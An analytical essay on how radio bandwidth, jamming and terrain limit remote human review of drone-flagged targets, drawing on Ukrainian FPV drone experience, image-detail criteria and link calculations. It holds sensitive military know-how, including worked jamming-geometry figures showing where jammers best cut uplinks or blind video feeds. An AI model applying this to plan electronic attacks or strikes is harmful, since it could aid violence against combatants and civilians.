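# Data-Link Bandwidth and Jamming as Limits on Remote Human Review of Flagged Targets

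## What a referral must carry and what a link can carry

In remote human review, a distant person decides cases that a machine's software cannot settle. Armed forces use or plan it for drones, ground sensors and underwater vehicles that look for targets. The software discards most of what the sensor picks up and passes doubtful or suspicious cases to an operator, who may be five kilometres away or on another continent. Each handover is a referral, and the image, sonar return or other signature that triggers it is the flagged input. Supporters see remote review as a way to use automation while keeping a human answerable for an attack. A data link connects the machine and its operator by radio, satellite, fiber or sound, and remote review works only if that link carries the evidence to the operator and the answer back in time.

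*Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ukraine had stepped up an AI-assisted drone campaign against Russian supply vehicles, and that Russian units had begun to paint some of them with vivid stripes. Todd Humphreys of that lab said the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures used to train the classifier, the software that labels objects. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Suppose a drone passes over a farm track before they have done so. Its camera picks up a striped shape beside a tree line, and the classifier gives "truck" and "decoy" almost equal scores, so the program sends the case to a person.

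The rule for referring an object to a human can be simple. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system in which one operator supervises several drones and sets two confidence thresholds. If the classifier's score passes the higher threshold, the drone stops, alerts the operator and waits. If the score falls between the two, the drone scans around the object, and the operator gets a low-priority alert with a time limit, which they can check if they have time. If the score never passes the higher threshold, the drone dismisses the object. No object counts as a target until the operator approves it.

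For the striped truck, four things must be sent. The drone sends the picture (or whatever other signature raised the doubt), the object's position with the time, and the software's guess, which is a label and a score. These go over the downlink, the half of the data link that brings pictures and data to the operator. The fourth, the operator's reply, goes over the uplink, which carries commands to the drone. Cellular engineers use the two words the other way round, because they treat the drone as a handset that sends its pictures up to the network.

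The target's position and the software's guess at what it is fit into a short text message, and sometimes that is enough. An officer who knows that a friendly column is on that track can refuse at once without seeing any sensor data. But a reviewer who receives only a grid reference and "truck, 55 percent" has nothing to check the software against, and can do little more than repeat its guess or refuse every doubtful case. To add information, that reviewer needs some of the sensor's own evidence, which takes much more bandwidth to send.

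### How much detail a person needs

The usual measure of picture detail dates from 1958, when John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, studied how well observers could make out military objects through an imaging device. He measured detail by how many cycles fit across the target, where a cycle is one light line and one dark line that a viewer can just tell apart. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list the number of cycles at which a group of observers has a 50 percent chance of success: 1.0 for detection (something of military interest is there), 1.4 for orientation (which way it lies), 4.0 for recognition (a tank and not a jeep) and 6.4 for identification (which kind of tank).

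A camera needs at least one row of pixels for the light line and one for the dark, so a cycle takes at least two pixels. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018), which applies the criteria to surveillance images, also counts pairs of pixel lines across the object's smaller dimension. Detection then takes 2 pixels, orientation about 3, recognition 8 and identification about 13. On a truck 2.5 metres wide, seen from above, each of those 13 pixels covers about 20 centimetres.

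Those are even odds, and nobody would want to approve an attack on even odds. A later version of the criteria gives the chance of success at other levels of detail. If N is the number of cycles on the target and N50 the number for even odds, then

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N50).

With half the required cycles, the chance falls to about 11 percent. With one and a half times the required number it rises to 82 percent, and with twice the number to 94 percent. A reviewer who has to identify the vehicle with some confidence therefore wants about 26 pixels across it. A truck of that size fits inside a square of 128 by 128 pixels, with a margin of ground around it. A small crop around one object, sent in place of the full picture, is called an image chip, and American drone programs have been moving toward this form. Cropping adds no detail, so if the camera put only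 8 pixels on the truck, the chip will also have only 8 pixels on it.

Sjaardema and colleagues collect half a century of attempts to repeat or refine these thresholds, and the results vary widely. In one study the detection threshold rose from 0.5 cycles in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. A set of eight visible-light tests gave thresholds from 0.72 to 11.7 cycles. When researchers in 2003 tested observers on 12 tanks without the fuel drums and other equipment that reveal a tank's type, the threshold was 7.5 cycles in visible light and 11.5 in infrared, so even odds required up to 23 pixels. The US Army's modelers have since moved to the Targeting Task Performance metric, which also accounts for contrast. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* equates one Johnson cycle with 2.7 of the new cycles for recognition and identification. The old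 criteria are good enough for estimating message size if 13 pixels is treated as a minimum.

Compressing an image into fewer bits also removes cycles, because it blurs the image even when it keeps every pixel. The relevant count is the number of cycles left in the image on the reviewer's screen.

### Why a sharp picture may not expose a decoy

Johnson's task was to tell one class of real equipment from another. A good decoy has the right outline at any resolution, and both sides in Ukraine make them. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes a video that spread on pro-war Russian social media in June 2023, in which a drone appeared to destroy a Ukrainian tank in a large explosion. Ukrainian footage then showed a laughing soldier pointing at the wreck of what seems to have been a plywood decoy.

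Switching to another sensor does not reliably expose a decoy. According to *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*, modern decoys copy the real weapon's thermal, radar and electronic signatures as well as its appearance, and a maker of inflatable vehicles told Forces News that the designs include a heat source. Crews also fake the activity around a decoy. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes Ukrainian teams that stay near a decoy air-defense unit and move its parts around, so that anyone watching over several days sees the routine of a working battery.

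The evidence that Sjaardema and colleagues gather suggests that reviewers benefit from seeing the features that distinguish one object from another. In a 1996 experiment, whether observers could make out such features explained differences in their performance better than range, target size or atmospheric conditions did. Viewing angle also matters a lot. In 2001 work on aircraft, the rate of correct identification varied by as much as 60 percent with angle alone. For the striped truck, this suggests that a second chip from another side may be worth more than a sharper version of the first. The second chip takes little bandwidth to send, but the drone has to fly round to take it.

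Review also puts the reviewer's side at a disadvantage, whatever the answer. The Modern War Institute notes that closer inspection sometimes exposes a decoy, but the decoy has still worked, because the inspection delayed the attack and gave the real unit time to fire or move. The decoy maker who spoke to Forces News said that even a fake the drone operator recognises is useful, because it leaves the operator less sure about the next vehicle. That doubt leads to more referrals over the same link to the same people.

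### Message sizes and sending times

A link's data rate is the number of bits it delivers per second. People often call this bandwidth, which strictly means the width of the radio channel in hertz. The time a link needs to send a message is the message's size divided by the data rate.

A text report of 200 bytes is 1,600 bits. It can hold a position, time, label, score and the drone's identity. An image chip of 128 by 128 pixels, compressed to one bit per pixel, is about 16 kbit. A full frame of 1280 by 720 pixels at half a bit per pixel is about 460 kbit. Ten seconds of video at 2 Mbit/s is 20 Mbit.

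| Message | Size | Time at 2 Mbit/s | Time at 50 kbit/s | Time at 5 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text report | 1,600 bits | under 0.001 s | 0.03 s | 0.3 s |
| Image chip, 128×128 | 16 kbit | 0.01 s | 0.33 s | 3.3 s |
| Full frame, 1280×720 | 460 kbit | 0.23 s | 9.2 s | 92 s |
| Ten seconds of video | 20 Mbit | 10 s | 400 s | 4,000 s |

The left-hand rate is that of a healthy video link. 3GPP (2023), which writes the standards for mobile phone networks, specifies 2 Mbit/s for the modest video a pilot needs while the drone is in sight, and 4 Mbit/s for the sharper picture needed once it is not. At 50 kbit/s the link still works, but its capacity is badly reduced. Sound can carry roughly 5 kbit/s through sea water over useful distances. All the times are for the payload alone, and a real link would take longer because it adds addressing, error correction and repeats.

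Two recent experiments with civil footage suggest that the assumed chip is about the right size. In *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) sent video at 0.8 Mbit/s along with still crops of selected vehicles, which averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 kilobytes (11 to 12 kbit) and added 1.5 to 3 percent to the traffic. They sent both because the video, at 15 frames a second, has only about 0.06 bits per pixel, enough to show something moving along a road but not the edges and texture needed to identify a vehicle. Under the better of two rules for choosing crops, 60 percent of the crops made a standard image classifier more confident than the same object cut from the video did. The average gain was small, though, and the trial used one video sequence and a classifier not trained on aerial images, so it is stronger evidence that crops add little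 traffic than that they help identify vehicles.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a system for finding missing hikers that sends more pixels. A small computer on the drone picks the 16 most person-like spots in each frame and sends a crop of each, 154 kilobytes in all, to a larger model on the ground, which scores them again. At two frames a second, each drone needs 2.46 Mbit/s, more than the video link in the table could carry, so sending crops saves capacity only when the drone sends few of them.

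By their figures, letting the drone choose which crops to send also loses some of the people its detector had marked. The 16 crops contained the person in 71 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for everything the on-board detector had marked. No reviewer, human or machine, can correct those misses, because the images never reach the ground. With the same 16 crops, the ground model found 53.7 percent of the people, compared with 44.9 percent using the drone's own scores. On-board screening, in which software on the machine decides which data are worth sending to a person, therefore limits what a review can catch, but the review still improves on screening alone.

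Sending time is one part of latency, the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance to the operator. The rest comes from taking and compressing the picture, from any relays, and from distance. Distance adds only about 17 millionths of a second over a 5-kilometre radio link, but about a quarter of a second for a signal sent up to a geostationary satellite and back down, whatever the satellite's data rate. An acoustic signal in water takes one second to travel 1.5 kilometres. A link can thus have a high data rate and still have high latency, which affects a pilot steering by the picture sooner than a reviewer looking at one still. 3GPP allows 140 milliseconds for the video a pilot uses to fly a drone out of sight.

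### What jamming does to the ceiling

All of this assumes that the link works as designed. Jamming sends radio energy into a receiver so that it cannot pick out the wanted signal. *Cybersecurity of High-Altitude Platform Stations* (2025) describes how, as jamming grows, the wanted signal weakens relative to the noise, errors increase, and the receiver finally loses the signal. Engineers measure the severity of jamming by the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the jammer's power divided by the wanted signal's power, both taken at the receiver. They give the ratio in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the jammer is ten times stronger than the signal at 10 dB and a hundred times stronger at 20 dB.

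Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that noise sets an upper limit on the data rate of any channel. If one counts the jammer's energy as additional noise, the limit is

C = B log₂(1 + S/(N + J))

where C is the data rate in bits per second, B the width of the channel in hertz, and S, N and J the received powers of the signal, the ordinary noise and the jammer. Take a channel 10 MHz wide in which the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise. Without a jammer, C is about 67 Mbit/s, enough for many video streams at once. A jammer as strong as the signal brings it down to about 10 Mbit/s. At a jamming-to-signal ratio of 10 dB about 1.4 Mbit/s remain, and at 20 dB about 0.14 Mbit/s.

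At the last figure, 0.14 Mbit/s, a full frame would arrive in a little over three seconds and a chip in about a tenth of a second, but real radios fail well before this limit. Shannon's limit assumes perfect coding over very long messages and a receiver that has already found the signal and stays locked to it. An ordinary video radio needs a signal clearly stronger than the interference. Without one, the picture breaks up and disappears instead of arriving more slowly. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* course slides express this as a minimum ratio of signal to jamming for each receiver, below which the jamming succeeds. Designers can lower that minimum by accepting fewer bits per second, which is one way a link ends up in the right-hand columns of the table.

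### Where each half of the link fails

A jammer acts only on receivers. The textbook *EW 102* gives the example of a drone, where jamming must reach the operator's ground station to cut the downlink, because the drone only transmits on that link. Jamming must reach the drone itself to cut the uplink. The ground station and the drone may be many kilometres apart, and one jammer seldom affects them equally.

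The difference follows from how radio power thins out with distance. In free space, the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance travelled. Write P for a transmitter's power, G for how strongly its antenna concentrates that power toward the receiver, and R for the distance to the receiver. The signal that arrives is then proportional to PG/R², and so is the jamming. In the ratio of the two, everything that belongs to the receiver cancels, and what remains is

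J/S = (P_J G_J / P_T G_T) × (R_T / R_J)²

with T for the operator's transmitter and J for the jammer. If both have equal powers and equal antennas, only the distances count. For a drone 5 kilometres from its operator and 0.5 kilometres from a jammer the ratio is (5/0.5)², or 100, which is 20 dB. The jammer needs no special power for this. It only has to stand near the place the drone is flying to. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, complains that planners dwell on the strength of the jammer and neglect the distance between the two ends of the link, which deserves equal attention.

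If the jammer is half a kilometre beyond the drone on the same line, it is 5.5 kilometres from the operator. At the ground station, the drone's signal has travelled 5 kilometres and the jamming 5.5, so with equal powers again the signal is slightly stronger. In the 10 MHz channel of the earlier example, the Shannon limit is about 11 Mbit/s for the downlink and 0.14 Mbit/s for the uplink. The operator may therefore receive a tolerable picture of the truck but be unable to send an answer.

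The calculation leaves out several effects. Drones transmit with little power, which hurts the downlink. Near the ground, signals weaken faster than the square of the distance. Hills and buildings may hide the jammer from the operator, or hide a low-flying drone from both, in which case the picture is lost even without jamming. Ukrainian crews face all these problems daily and lose many radio-controlled drones to them. Still, the dependence on distance has been measured. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) describes a test in which a jammer moved around at walking pace near a Wi-Fi network, and the damage to the data rate changed with the jammer's distance from the receiver.

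The uplink and downlink are also less independent than the geometry suggests. In many modern radio systems, the receiver confirms each block of data and the sender repeats whatever did not get through. For a drone's pictures, those confirmations travel on the uplink. In *Interference-Asymmetric UAV Remote Control Links*, Lee, Maeng and colleagues (2025) measured drone control links and then simulated uplink interference that blocked the confirmations. The downlink's data rate dropped substantially, although nothing was interfering with the downlink itself. A jammer near the target can therefore disrupt both the drone's pictures and the reviewer's answer.

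The operator's reply to a referral is small. It has to identify the flagged input, answer yes, no or "look again", and prove that it comes from the operator. 3GPP puts a typical steering command at 24 bytes and a command to fly to a new point at 100 bytes. Even the larger of these takes only 0.16 seconds to send at 5 kbit/s. A pilot who steers by hand has to send a 24-byte command every 40 milliseconds, or 4.8 kbit/s, while the video coming back takes 4 Mbit/s, more than 800 times as much. The picture is the part of a referral that needs a high data rate, and it has to reach the operator's end. The reply needs very little, but it has to reach the drone, where a jammer protecting the target is most effective. One short message is far more likely to get through there than a continuous stream of steering commands, as long as the drone's receiver is built to pick up slow, short messages.

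### The time test

A drone closing on its target sets a deadline. The answer must reach it before it reaches the target, so

sending time + human decision time + reply time < distance ÷ speed.

For a drone 500 metres out and flying at 20 metres per second, the right-hand side is 25 seconds. With a healthy link at 2 Mbit/s, the full frame takes a quarter of a second and the reply almost no time, leaving the reviewer nearly all of the 25 seconds. At 50 kbit/s the frame takes 9.2 seconds and leaves the reviewer less than 16. At 5 kbit/s the frame would arrive more than a minute after the drone, while a chip takes 3.3 seconds and leaves the reviewer more than 21. To give a person ten seconds for review, the link has to deliver about 31 kbit/s for the full frame or a little over 1 kbit/s for the chip.

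Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce a 1978 model of how long observers take to find a target in an image. When the image has just enough detail for half of observers to ever find the target, those who do take an average of 6.8 seconds for a single field of view. After 16 seconds, about 90 percent of them have found it, so the overall chance is about 45 percent. The average time is inversely proportional to the number of cycles on the target, so doubling the cycles halves the time, and it also raises the overall chance above 90 percent.

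Doubling the detail of the whole frame quadruples its bits, so at 50 kbit/s it would take 37 seconds to send, well past the deadline. A chip, or close crop, with doubled detail is 256 pixels on a side and takes 1.3 seconds. On a narrow link, only a chip gives the reviewer both a sharp picture and time to look at it.

The model covers searching a scene for a target. It doesn't cover judging whether a truck already found is a plywood decoy, which may well take longer. Sjaardema and colleagues review one study in which observers under pressure found targets faster, and another in which soldiers tended to react to what they saw while civilians waited until they were certain. So reviewers given a 25-second deadline may answer quickly but not well.

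Referrals also queue. If three drones refer a case to one reviewer at the same moment and each case takes eight seconds to review, the last drone gets its answer after 24 seconds, leaving one second for transmission. False alarms lengthen the queue. Even with the ground model filtering detections, Venkat and Anjali's search system produced about 77 false detections a minute for each drone at two frames a second. Many were repeated detections of the same rock or bush, which software could merge, but no reviewer could check every detection individually at that rate.

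A faster drone leaves proportionally less time for review. At 40 metres per second, the drone in the example has 12.5 seconds instead of 25, and sending the full frame at 50 kbit/s leaves the reviewer about three seconds. A drone that can stop or circle can wait longer, as the search drones in the *Advising Agent* study do when they hold position for the operator's reply. How long it can wait depends on its battery and, over a battlefield, on how long the truck stays where it is and how long the drone survives above it. A small attack drone on a one-way flight has little battery or time to spare. If no reply comes in time, it will do whatever its designers or crew chose for that case before take-off.

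## Radio-controlled attack drones in Ukraine under jamming

The ordinary attack drone of the Russia–Ukraine war is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small four-propeller aircraft that carries an explosive charge and has no software that could refer a target to a human. Its pilot watches video from the forward camera through goggles, finds the target, decides whether to hit it and steers the drone into it. The whole flight is one continuous referral, with live video going to the pilot and steering commands coming back. Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews. The pilots of this war probably have more experience than anyone else of making targeting decisions over links the enemy is trying to jam.

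### From launch to impact

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) is an account by a former Slovak officer who spent six months of 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer with an FPV unit in the Donbas. In the best conditions, a drone struck about 15 minutes after a request, but conditions were often worse. As many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of radio channels, and a team might wait half an hour for one to come free. The team could not launch while Ukraine's own jammers were running, which sometimes lasted several hours. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the receiver for the pilot's commands or the video transmitter.

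The cheap drones Jajcay's team flew had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot steered by landmarks in the video and by a navigator's spoken directions. The navigator usually saw the FPV drone's video and the feeds of reconnaissance drones following the target. A pilot who loses the video on the way to the target can therefore no longer follow the route.

The team may be 10 kilometres from the target. Even over open ground, the signal reaching the operator is a hundredth as strong at 10 kilometres as at one. Other drones are in the air, including Russian ones on the same channels. When two drones on the same channel meet, they interfere with each other's signals, usually causing a crash.

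A drone's descent can weaken its radio link more than its distance from the operator does. Suppose the operator's antenna stands 10 metres high, and a line of 20-metre trees grows 100 metres short of the target. The trees block the antenna's line of sight to anything at the target below about 20 metres. A drone that comes down one metre for every four it covers drops below that line 82 metres before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, which Calibre Defence's *The view from a fibre optic FPV* says a typical model can reach, it hits the target about three seconds later. Some of the signal still bends over the trees or passes through them, but the link is much weaker. A hill or a tall building can cut it completely, and Jajcay's team sometimes could not attack a target because it was behind one.

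Drones also face jamming near the target, because vehicles and infantry on both sides carry small jammers. Soldiers who hear a drone often switch on their jammers before they know whose drone it is. Jajcay's team lost drones to Ukrainian troops this way. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) warn that jamming can collapse friendly networks and that units have to coordinate it down to platoon level.

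### Why the picture fails before the controls

Reporting from 2026 mostly describes jamming as hurting the video more than the pilot's commands, although a jammer beside the target ought to do the reverse. Schwennesen visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026 and reported in *Eyewitness to war* that control links had held up well against Russian jamming, while video remained an acute weakness for both sides. One engineer told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot and had little interest in taking over the drone. According to 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash, said around June 2026 that Russian front-line jammers now concentrate on the video to blind the pilot just before the strike.

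The difference in size between the two signals explains much of this. Under the strongest jamming in the earlier example, the remaining 0.14 Mbit/s could carry nearly thirty streams of steering commands, but only about a thirtieth of one video feed. That leaves enough spare capacity to repeat the commands or spread them thinly over many channels, so that a few blocked pieces do not matter, but none to protect the video in the same way.

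The jammer also does not have to be near the target to degrade the video. Schwennesen describes Russian jammers that work from high ground well behind the front. If a jammer is 15 kilometres from the operator and sends a hundred times the drone's power in that direction, the jamming at the operator's antenna is a little under twice as strong as the video signal when the drone is 2 kilometres from the operator. At 10 kilometres, it is 44 times as strong. The picture gets worse as the drone flies away from the operator, even if the jammer does not move or change its power.

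Most front-line FPVs still send analog video, according to Schwennesen, and analog video has no data rate for the crew to lower. As jamming increases, the pilot's goggles fill with more static, which pilots call snow. Digital video is clearer and resists jamming better, but it costs more and adds latency. Schwennesen compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 0.6 metres in the shorter time and 2.8 metres, more than the width of a truck, in the longer one. One of Molloy's interviewees said that Ukrainian crews had already moved from purely analog to digital video, partly because anyone with a suitable receiver can watch an analog feed and see which target the pilot has picked. The two accounts disagree about how far this change has gone, and practice probably varies between units.

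Pilots' commands still sometimes fail to reach a drone even when its video gets through. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The video shows repeated warnings that the drone has lost the pilot's signal, while the camera keeps transmitting. That drone had software to help with the last stretch of the attack. An ordinary drone would have sent a usable picture that its pilot could not act on.

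### Changing channels and adding relays

Drones and jammers have been adapted to each other in several rounds since 2022. Kostiuk and colleagues, who interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, begin with the commercial quadcopters that Ukrainian units flew in spring 2022 to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers, and the Ukrainians then added amplifiers and better antennas. FPV drones arrived in numbers in early 2023, and during that year jammers shrank from several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier or a car could carry. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, appeared in 2024. In *Ukraine war* (2024), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London, a researcher explained that analysts could identify the Russian ones because their video stayed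 clean under interference.

Crews that stayed with radio spread out over more channels. Molloy reports that FPVs mainly used two bands in 2023 but a far wider range by 2025, and that jammers along the front still do not cover all of it. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s prominent drone expert “Flash”*, Beskrestnov says Ukraine has the same problem jamming Russian drones, and that simple jamming across a broad range no longer works because there are too many options to cover. He wanted manufacturers to supply the Ukrainian front with more jammers aimed at video, so both sides have settled on the video link as the weak point.

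A new channel helps only until the other side notices it. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed an analyst from Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, who studies which channels Russian jammers cover and tells pilots about the gaps. He said the hardest part was knowing what was happening on the battlefield that day and guessing a little of what would happen the next. Each team that moves to a quiet channel also adds traffic to it.

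To deal with terrain and distance, a relay drone hovers between the team and the target, passing the FPV's video to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the FPV. From high enough, it can see over trees that hide a descending FPV from the ground, so it helps most during the descent, when the pilot most needs to see. RSI Europe, a Lithuanian company that makes relay equipment, reports that relays have become the dominant practice on the more mobile parts of the front. It also cites estimates that relays make FPVs two to five times as effective, which it says come from press reports and drone operators' social media channels. No controlled study supports these estimates.

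The same company acknowledges that a relay requires a second drone and a second operator, and that if it goes down, the team cannot fly until a replacement is up. A small relay can hover for about 20 minutes, and enemy drones hunt it while it does. Militarnyi's *Russians increase the range and stability of FPV drones* adds that a relay occupies several channels at once, which is a serious drawback where a dozen teams already share a few. A relay also does not eliminate jamming. Its receiver is closer to the FPV and so picks up the video better, but at its height it may also have a clear line of sight to the jammer. Speaking of Russia's longer-range drones, Beskrestnov told UNITED24 Media that every extra relay slows the link and lengthens the delay, and that the Russians use no more than two or three.

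According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), by September 2026 cable drones had grown from about a fifth to 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. Radio control has lasted longer elsewhere. In October 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv said that the Russians opposite still relied largely on radio-controlled FPVs. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, attributes this to a shortage of trained operators.

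### How many drones get through

The best-known estimate of losses comes from Watling and Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which RUSI published in early 2025. They estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs fail to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. The figure is based on conversations with many crews and on visits to five brigades and several assault units in November 2024 and January 2025. RUSI describes the report as a series of field notes, not an academic study. The figure does not separate failures caused by jamming from those caused by weather, faults or pilot error.

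Jajcay kept his own statistics and divided them, at least in part. He counted a success only when the drone flew to the target, identified it correctly, hit it and exploded.

| Outcome of a sortie in Jajcay's unit, 2024–25 | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Hit the target, warhead failed | about 10% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
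| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

The last row is 100 minus the other rows. It must include dead batteries, collisions with trees and power lines, misses, and drones that flew behind a hill, but Jajcay gives no separate figure for any of them. Interference of some kind caused about 37 percent of sorties to fail, which is nearly two-thirds of all failures. Jajcay does not give the number of sorties, and the results come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting.

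The 31 percent is partly a judgment made after the event. A jammer, a hill, a dead battery and another drone on the channel can all leave the pilot with blank goggles, and Jajcay does not explain how his team told them apart. The Typhoon analyst described the work this takes. When a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, the unit reviews the channel, altitude and route, and it collects such records over time to find a pattern. Still, a team that knows enemy jammers are running in the area will often judge correctly.

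Weather hardly appears in the table because it mostly stops drones from flying at all. When Jajcay included the missions that his team declined for weather, technical problems or interference, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies 43 to 115 refusals for every 100 sorties flown. Jamming caused some of those refusals, though nobody can say how many, so 31 percent understates its effect.

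By the same count, 53 percent of sorties reached the target, including those whose warheads failed, while RUSI's range implies 20 to 40 percent. The difference may come from which drones each source counted. If a quarter of the drones never take off and 53 percent of the rest arrive, about 40 percent of all drones supplied reach a target, which is the top of RUSI's range. It is unclear whether RUSI's sources counted drones that failed on the ground.

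No comparable rate has appeared for 2026. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) reports the number of verified strikes from January to about June, but not the number of flights. Dividing strikes by drones used would not give a comparable rate, because the strike count covers every kind of drone, including reusable bombers. Units also exchange points from confirmed strikes for equipment, so they have a strong reason to document hits and none to document losses. Claims from the jamming side have the opposite bias. The Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) puts the share of Russian drones the corps suppresses at "up to 95%". It gives no method and was published on a day honouring the corps' electronic warfare specialists. The figure is a best case and combines reconnaissance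 drones with FPVs.

### What the pilot sees in the last seconds

The picture gets more detailed as the drone closes in, so the detail a reviewer needs arrives last. If a cheap camera spreads 640 pixels over a 120-degree view, a truck 2.5 metres across fills the 8 pixels needed for recognition when the drone is about 95 metres away, and the 13 needed for identification at 59 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, those distances leave 3.4 and 2.1 seconds before impact. The drone in the earlier example dropped behind the trees 82 metres out. Its pilot would just have had time to see that the target was a truck, but would have lost the clear line of sight almost a second before the picture was detailed enough to identify what kind.

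People are harder to recognise, because someone half a metre wide fills 13 pixels only at about 12 metres, 0.4 seconds before the drone arrives, and a raised arm fills fewer. A loaded drone may fly at half that speed, which would double the time to 0.8 seconds. A pilot might recognise a decoy, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender only in this final stretch, where terrain, nearby jammers and distance from the operator all degrade the picture. Calibre Defence describes a typical strike video as a grainy feed with several error signs flashing, which goes blank at the last moment and is followed by a second drone's view of the result.

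The reconnaissance drone flies higher, where it keeps its line of sight, and lets the navigator view the target from another angle and for longer than the FPV's pilot can. In Jajcay's unit, the vast majority of sorties went against targets that another weapon had already struck, so someone had identified them before the FPV took off. The FPV's own video then served mainly for aiming. This arrangement is weakest when the FPV searches for targets itself, or when the situation changes after the reconnaissance drone has stopped filming the target.

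Russian drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine also show that pilots can fail to take care even when the video link works. The Institute for the Study of War collected a sample of Ukrainian official reports of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025. It notes that live video should let pilots take more care, but that Russian FPVs often hit targets that were plainly civilian. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province amounted to crimes against humanity.

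Much less is on record about what pilots do when the picture breaks up. Jajcay gives one clear account, in which a pilot whose signal fades close to the ground can climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia carries it there after control is lost. He notes that this is too inaccurate to work well against a doorway or a window, but does not discuss whether the pilot could still be sure of the target. He also describes missions his team turned down before launch because of interference, but no case of a pilot breaking off an attack because the picture was too poor to trust.

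The drone's design gives a pilot who is unsure of a target few ways to delay the attack. According to Jajcay, FPVs cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger over a target. Calibre Defence puts their flight time at around seven minutes, and a 10-kilometre flight at 100 kilometres an hour takes six. A pilot who turns away at that range for a better look will probably lose the drone without hitting anything. If the drone is instead left to carry on towards the target by inertia, the pilot cannot see what is in front of it or call it off.

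## Drones that carry on after the link drops

Without terminal guidance, an FPV drone that loses its link to the pilot can only coast, and it misses if the target turns or the wind shifts. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that uses its camera to steer it to a target over the last part of the flight. Once it has started, it needs no data link, so jamming near the target no longer stops the attack. But a person has to make the last decision earlier, usually from a worse picture, and often cannot reverse it.

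### From the pilot's decision to impact

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how crews use the software. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. With one widely used system, the VGI-9, the pilot flies to the target area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen. After confirming a target by eye, the pilot triggers lock-on, and the software begins to track that target in the camera image. The drone then descends on the chosen point by itself. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections to its course.

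The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square closed around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the company's newer drone, whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot selected a moving car driven by an employee, saw a red flash that meant the software had locked on, and let go of the control stick.

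The intercepted Ukrainian video that Euromaidan Press reported on shows the same sequence in combat. At 56 seconds, after the pilot's signal has dropped several times, a menu appears with a message that the drone is awaiting target confirmation. By 1 minute 2 seconds, the drone has locked on, the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the chosen point without further input. About six seconds passed between the prompt and the attack, though the pilot may have been studying the target for some time before the prompt appeared. The video became public through a Telegram channel, and the news outlet Defense Express interpreted the on-screen messages. The video is better evidence for the order of events than for what the pilot could make out.

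The confirmation got through on an uplink that had just failed several times, perhaps because it was a single message. Steering the drone by hand over the last 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour would have required 450 messages.

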